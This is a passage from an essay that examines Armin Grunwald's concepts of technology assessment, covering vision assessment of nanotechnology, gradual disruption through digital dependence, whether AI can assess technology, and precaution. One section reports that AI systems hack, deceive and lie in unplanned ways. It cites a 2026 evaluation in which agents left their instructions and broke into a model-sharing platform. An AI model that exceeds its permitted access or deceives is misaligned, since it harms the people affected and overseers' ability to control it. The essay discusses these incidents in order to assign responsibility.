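This third mode grew out of the debate about nanotechnology, which works with structures around a millionth of a millimetre across. The engineer Eric Drexler had predicted a bright future for it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay called "Why the future doesn't need us". *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken*, a chapter by Karlsruhe researchers, reports that the TAB had to deal with visions resembling science fiction when it studied the subject. Members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted guidance, but hardly anyone knew what the products would be, and the usual risk assessments were impossible.

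Scenarios did not help either, because, as Grunwald writes, they can no longer orient anyone when the best case is paradise and the worst is the end of the world. Hope of paradise would justify developing the technology as fast as possible, fear of the apocalypse would justify a ban, and no strategy is robust across both scenarios.

Grunwald therefore proposed to assess the debate about nanotechnology. Assessors would exclude no contribution in advance, whether it came from Drexler, Joy, industry or a civic group. For each one, they would examine what knowledge its author claims, how well founded that knowledge is, which values the contribution contains, and what interests the author has. They would also look for alternative meanings that nobody took up. Some analysts had estimated that the future market for nanotechnology products would be worth enormous sums. Grunwald would treat such figures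 as contributions to the debate and as signs of a demand for numbers where no sound ones exist, not as data.

Grunwald expects that, at best, this will help people debate more openly and see their own assumptions more clearly. A minister who has to decide next week whether to allow a certain nanoparticle in food will get no answer from it.

Two of Grunwald's claims about this mode go too far. He writes that where forecasts and scenarios fail, we can learn only about ourselves from pictures of the future. But a vision of robots that assemble objects atom by atom also contains a claim about physics and chemistry, which specialists can examine. He also writes that research into consequences was completely impossible in such debates, and that even attempting it would be absurd. Yet the philosopher Karafyllis (2009) points out in *Facts or Fiction?* that companies were already selling cosmetics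 with nanoparticles that carried vitamins into deeper layers of the skin. She agrees that a thorough risk assessment of nanotechnology was not yet possible. But the term "nanotechnology" covered both face creams on sale and imaginary robots, and it was only for the robots that assessors had nothing but visions to study.

### Karafyllis's critique of vision assessment

Karafyllis criticises *vision assessment*, the method from which Grunwald later developed the hermeneutic approach. Her main objection is that it evaluates whether a technology is desirable without sound knowledge of whether it is feasible. She adds that academics who write at length about nanotechnology make it seem more real than it is. Most of the public was not interested, so there was hardly a social debate to analyse.

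She also finds the method undemocratic. Assessors collect visions from scientists and the media, so the views of experts and journalists stand in for those of society. Calling nanotechnology a "future technology" presupposes that people will want it. Scenario writers can answer for the values they put into their scenarios, but vision assessors select and combine other people's values, which makes their own harder to see. She thinks ethicists could sometimes refuse the money for assessing pure visions.

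The Karlsruhe researchers have since conceded part of this. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues write in *Vision Assessment* that ITAS has been developing the approach since 2012. They admit that many earlier projects dealt with visions but had no analytical concepts or methods specific to technology assessment. Teams borrowed from the humanities and social sciences, depending on what their members knew.

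Grunwald's later version of vision assessment also addresses some of Karafyllis's points. She thought the method could help expose ideologies if it examined who sets the agenda, who pays and who spreads persuasive images. Grunwald asks similar questions about who gives a technology its meaning and with what interests. Karafyllis also accused the method of seeking consensus on one future, but this does not fit his later writings, where he treats disagreement as a reflection of a plural society. Her point about participation is still a problem, because people who have never heard of a technology contribute nothing to the debate about it, so an assessment of the debate will miss them.

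### Answering for what a technology means

Karafyllis also worried about who takes responsibility. Grunwald's *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (2017) addresses this, though not in reply to her. "NEST" stands for new and emerging science and technology. Grunwald observes that a laboratory result causes a public debate only after someone connects it with a story about society. Human enhancement, for instance, could mean compensating for unequal natural abilities or breeding super-humans to compete for top jobs. The geneticist Craig Venter presented synthetic biology as a solution to the world's energy problem.

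Grunwald describes what happens next as a hermeneutic circle, a term he takes from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. People discuss, dispute and modify the first meaning, and each round starts from the understanding reached in the previous one. He argues that the first meaning strongly influences what people later regard as an opportunity or a risk, and sometimes affects where research money goes. So those who give a technology its meaning should be accountable for doing so, including the assessors, who produce their own pictures of the future, use those of others and observe how they spread.

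The argument depends on how much the first framing of a technology shapes later debate, and Grunwald supports the claim that it matters mainly with examples. For nanotechnology, he suggests that the circle might have begun with a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman in 1959 or with Drexler's book 27 years later. Even in his best-studied case, then, it is unclear which framing began the circle, let alone how strongly it shaped the rest. He also accepts that later speakers can reverse a meaning.

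The case for holding people responsible for what they say about a new technology does not depend on early statements being decisive, though. People are responsible only for effects they could have had some idea of, and nobody could foresee what nanotechnology would do to society in fifty years. The effects of a story about nanotechnology come much sooner. A scientist who promises that synthetic biology will solve the energy problem cannot know whether it will, but can expect the promise to affect next year's funding.

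## What the concepts say about digital technology and AI

Politicians and businesspeople say that society must make itself fit for digitalisation, as though its course were already settled and people had little left to decide. Grunwald considers this a revival of technological determinism. In his interview with Frigo, he says that opposing it sometimes makes him feel like an itinerant preacher.

Chapter 6 of the 2025 edition (pages 189 to 219) opens with digitalisation as a process that gives assessors new problems and new methods. It closes with ethics and anthropology, the study of what human beings are. Grunwald explains this extension in the interview by saying that people now compare themselves with AI systems, so assessors can no longer avoid asking what a human being is. Almost half the chapter is about gradual disruption, under a heading in which Grunwald asks whether such disruptions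 are unintended consequences.

### Gradual disruption

In *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, Grunwald (2024) defines a disruption as the break-up of conditions that had long been stable. The word usually refers to something sudden, like a pandemic or an invasion, but in his definition the speed can vary. A gradual disruption builds up, often unnoticed, until those conditions break, causing considerable damage. He compares it to the V-belt in an old car, which wears a little every day but works reliably until it snaps.

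Dependence on digital infrastructure fits this comparison best. Grunwald describes how cashless payment began as a convenience alongside cash, then became the usual way to pay, and may become the only one. Customers hardly notice the individual steps, but once cash is gone, nobody can buy bread when the network fails. Grunwald calls such total dependence a *latent disruption* and thinks societies probably reached it long ago with many digital systems.

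With AI, people can also become dependent on a machine's judgement. Grunwald mentions automated decisions in policing and social services, where people tend to trust the output even though they cannot see how it was produced. Humm and Lingner describe a similar process in medicine in *KI-Systeme*, a 2021 introduction to a set of articles on AI. If an AI system diagnoses well for years, doctors may come to trust it blindly, and a new generation may lack the skill to question it. This is Jonas's point about technology that works, since frequent mistakes would keep the doctors alert.

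Grunwald's other examples are harder to fit to the V-belt comparison. People may adapt their behaviour to what machines can process, for instance in traffic with self-driving cars, and lose freedoms in the name of safety. Planners may rely so heavily on past data that they stop imagining a different future. Competition may leave no time for reflection. These would be serious losses, but it is unclear what would fail suddenly, as a belt does. They are more like the printing press, another of his illustrations, which changed societies over many decades and looks like a break only in hindsight.

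A government can look for the breaking point of dependence on the internet by testing how long shops and hospitals can work without it. A government has no comparable test for whether people are losing the ability to imagine a different future, so the concept is less useful there.

Grunwald says he is describing possibilities, not how probable they are. He also calls gradual disruption an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, because people may learn of the consequences only when the break comes. This is surprising, because he otherwise considers the dilemma exaggerated. His comparison with climate change suggests a milder view. Over forty years, evidence and scientific understanding grew as the danger came closer, so governments had a period in which they knew enough to act, even if they used it badly.

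### Intentions, dominance and the companies behind AI

Grunwald had already written about digitalisation for general readers in *Der unterlegene Mensch* (the inferior human being). In the foreword, Grunwald (2018) says that the worries most prominent in the media turned out not to be the real ones, and that deeper problems lay behind them. He hopes readers will not become passive fatalists, and warns against leaving digitalisation to IT experts or to global AI and data companies.

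Grunwald makes a similar argument in the interview. When Frigo asks what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI", Grunwald objects to the phrase. He answers that AI calculates and has neither a will nor intentions. He prefers to see it as a technical means to an end, like a wheelchair or a washing machine. This view follows from his rejection of determinism.

Grunwald then applies an idea from his work on nanotechnology, that people assign meanings to a technology. On this view, AI is dominant only because people accept it as dominant. They hand over their decisions and trust the results, so he considers them guilty of failing to shape AI rather than victims of it. Finally, he returns to the idea that determinism is an ideology that serves the powerful. Companies develop AI for their business models and new markets, and people who fear that "the AI" will take control forget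 those companies.

Many experts share the worry about companies. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European AI experts. In the first round, 55 per cent of the 22 respondents were especially concerned about the concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, a larger share than for disinformation or discrimination. Only two of the 22 came from industry, and a panel with more industry members might have answered differently.

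The claim that people merely assign dominance to AI is weaker. Dominance may begin that way, but one person cannot take it back, as Grunwald's own example of cash shows. A customer who loses faith in cashless payment still cannot use coins if no shop accepts them. Likewise, an official may distrust an AI system and still have to follow it because nobody in the office can do the work without it any more.

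The claim about intentions has also become harder to rely on. *KI außer Kontrolle*, a September 2026 magazine article from 1E9, describes AI systems that increasingly hack, deceive and lie in ways their developers did not plan. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went outside their instructions during a security evaluation and broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

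This does not prove that the agents wanted anything in the way people do. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg, interviewed in hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), holds that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are rooted in a real and social environment. But even if he and Grunwald are right, that is not very reassuring, because agents can look for ways around obstacles and washing machines do not. To predict what an agent will do, people have to ask what it is trying to achieve and what means it has, whether or not it has a will. Grunwald's comparison with household machines leaves this out.

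His emphasis on developers does help to determine who is responsible for such an incident. A company built the agents and decided how to test and supervise them, so it cannot blame "the AI". Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that it could not foresee such behaviour, but that argument has been hard to make since. Holding the developer responsible gives it a reason to keep agents within bounds, though it doesn't show how to do so.

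The incident also complicates Grunwald's 1996 distinction, in which laboratory tests can settle a machine's analytic consequences. This assumes that the laboratory is closed, but when the machine is an agent, the test itself can affect people outside.

### Can AI do technology assessment?

Frigo also asks whether AI systems could do technology assessment themselves. Grunwald suggests asking ChatGPT about the consequences of gene editing, and expects the answer to be better than complete nonsense. But he calls this a simulation of technology assessment, which lacks the process that makes an assessment good. He gives four reasons. Three correspond to the dimensions of his model, and the fourth concerns traceability.

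Grunwald argues that AI can anticipate only by extending patterns in old data, whereas people can also think independently of the data or contrary to them. Forecasting results from 2026 count against part of this argument. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas the gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points.

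People have no data from the future either, and relying on the past evidently did not stop the machines from doing well in the contest. But the contest questions differ from those a parliament asks about a technology that does not exist yet, because somebody had already formulated them and the answers arrived within months. They are closer to a question about next year's bicycle sales than to one about the suburbs in 2050. In the case of CFCs, nobody had even formulated the right question. A high score in the contest is therefore weak evidence of skill at long-range assessment. People have no comparable record either, so Grunwald's belief that they do this better than AI remains untested.

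Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design than existing ones for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. A detector's performance follows from its design and the laws of physics, so it is close to an analytic consequence. This success is little evidence that AI can predict contingent consequences, which nobody can calculate from a design.

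Grunwald's argument from inclusion is much stronger. People who will have to live with a technology may not have heard of it yet, so no data set contains their views on it. An AI system's account of what a citizens' panel would decide is therefore made up. Even a perfect imitation would not be enough. The dictator in Grunwald's example could use AI to predict exactly what his opponents think of his surveillance system without giving them any say in it.

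However, Grunwald is thinking of a chatbot that answers questions. An agent that invited real citizens and passed on their objections would be a different case. Studies by people can also lack inclusion. The experts in Ojanen and colleagues' survey considered greater citizen participation in AI policy desirable but less likely to happen.

Grunwald says that AI determines relevance mainly by how often something occurs in the data, while assessors often look for weak signals, which are rare. This oversimplifies current systems. Language models learn from patterns in text, but developers also train them on people's judgements of their answers, and a user can ask specifically for neglected effects. Grunwald's more general point about complexity management, that somebody has to take responsibility for what a study leaves out, is more convincing. A parliament cannot hold an AI system to account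 for an omission, even if the system suggested it.

Grunwald's last objection is that AI systems are black boxes. He asks who could judge the quality of a result that nobody can trace back to the input data: "Another AI?" But his 1996 standard requires a forecast to have reasons that anyone can follow and criticise. Readers can examine the reasons in a text without knowing how its author arrived at them, as they do with human experts. An if/then chain drafted by AI could meet this standard if people checked every link.

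According to Spektrum, nobody understands why the new detector design works. That may be tolerable for a detector, because physicists can test it. Nobody can test a forecast about society in 2050 in this way, so such a forecast is useless unless the assessor can give reasons for it.

Grunwald says it would be too easy to answer that humans must do technology assessment. But his strongest arguments come close to that answer, because they require the people affected to take part and someone to take responsibility for the choices. His doubts about what AI can do are less well founded. He welcomes AI as a tool, for instance to improve a study's data or simulate possible futures, and the forecasting results suggest that it could already help with the smaller questions.

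### Acting before the evidence is in

Better tools will not remove every uncertainty about severe risks. Grunwald's rule is that speculative consequences can hardly guide concrete decisions. This is a problem for AI, because innovation may be so fast that decisions have to be made while the consequences are still speculative. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the Collingridge dilemma is perhaps nowhere more apparent than in AI. The risks are difficult to forecast until companies have deployed AI systems at scale, and laws take years to pass.

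Views of what seems speculative can also change quickly. In 2021 Humm and Lingner wrote that every AI application so far was designed for specific purposes, and they saw it as a first task of technology assessment to calm exaggerated hopes and fears. General-purpose models have since made that description of AI outdated. An assessor who dismisses a fear as speculative should therefore expect to revise the judgement soon.

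Defenders of precaution would act earlier. A 2007 report on synthetic nanoparticles for EKAH, the Swiss ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, defends the principle that a threat of severe and irreversible harm justifies limits on research and companies, even without an established scientific risk analysis. *The Idea of Precaution*, which makes recommendations on new biotechnologies, adds that people can justify precaution ethically whichever theory of risk they hold.

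The dispute is partly about who has to prove what. *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* describes how supporters of genetically modified crops accepted only positive evidence of harm as a basis for regulation, while critics tried, mostly without success, to supply it. This demand favours the supporters, because the technology goes ahead if regulators wait for such evidence.

Grunwald accepts much of the case for precaution. The last chapter of the 2025 edition has a section of about three pages on risk, precaution and resilience. In *Parlamentarische Technikfolgenabschätzung und Risikokommunikation* (2022), Grunwald writes that introducing technology by trial and error is neither rational nor ethically responsible. In the interview, he says that many cases need a precautionary approach, but he gives no rule for recognising them.

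His article on gradual disruption shows how difficult such a rule would be. He rejects the advice that ethicists should hold back until they know more, but he also says that mere suspicion is not enough to give a danger high priority, even if the result would be disastrous. He asks how much evidence would justify spending money or restricting freedoms, and leaves the question open. The Swiss report differs from this less than it may seem, because its author could draw on research, though incomplete, into the risks of nanoparticles.

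Assessors could use if/then chains to explore the question further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction on AI agents costs €10 million and would reliably prevent an accident costing €10 billion. On average, the restriction is worth its price if the chance of the accident is above one in a thousand. Perhaps nobody can estimate that chance, but assessors can still ask whether anyone has good reasons to think it is lower. This approach doesn't need the single probabilities that, as Stirling (2016) notes, critics of precaution usually want. Someone must still describe the accident and put a price on it, which may be impossible if the harm is irreversible.

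The calculation also leaves out who would suffer the accident. In the 2022 article, Grunwald says that risk involves uncertainty, undesirability and a distribution of benefits and dangers among people. A company that profits from its agents may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, while the people whose hospital could lose its computers may not. Grunwald would leave the choice between these views to parliament.

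Parliament could choose a measure between a ban and doing nothing. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station* lists criteria for precautionary measures that the European Commission set out in 2000. Among other things, the measures should be proportional, open to review and able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For AI, this could mean limiting what agents may access until their developer shows that they are safe.

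Such a rule would suit Grunwald's insistence on looking at the companies behind AI, which know most about their own systems. In *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026), the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a German IT research institute, demanded that technology bosses open the black box, and the rule would partly meet that demand. A speculative danger can justify making the developer investigate before release, even if it may not justify permanently banning a type of agent.
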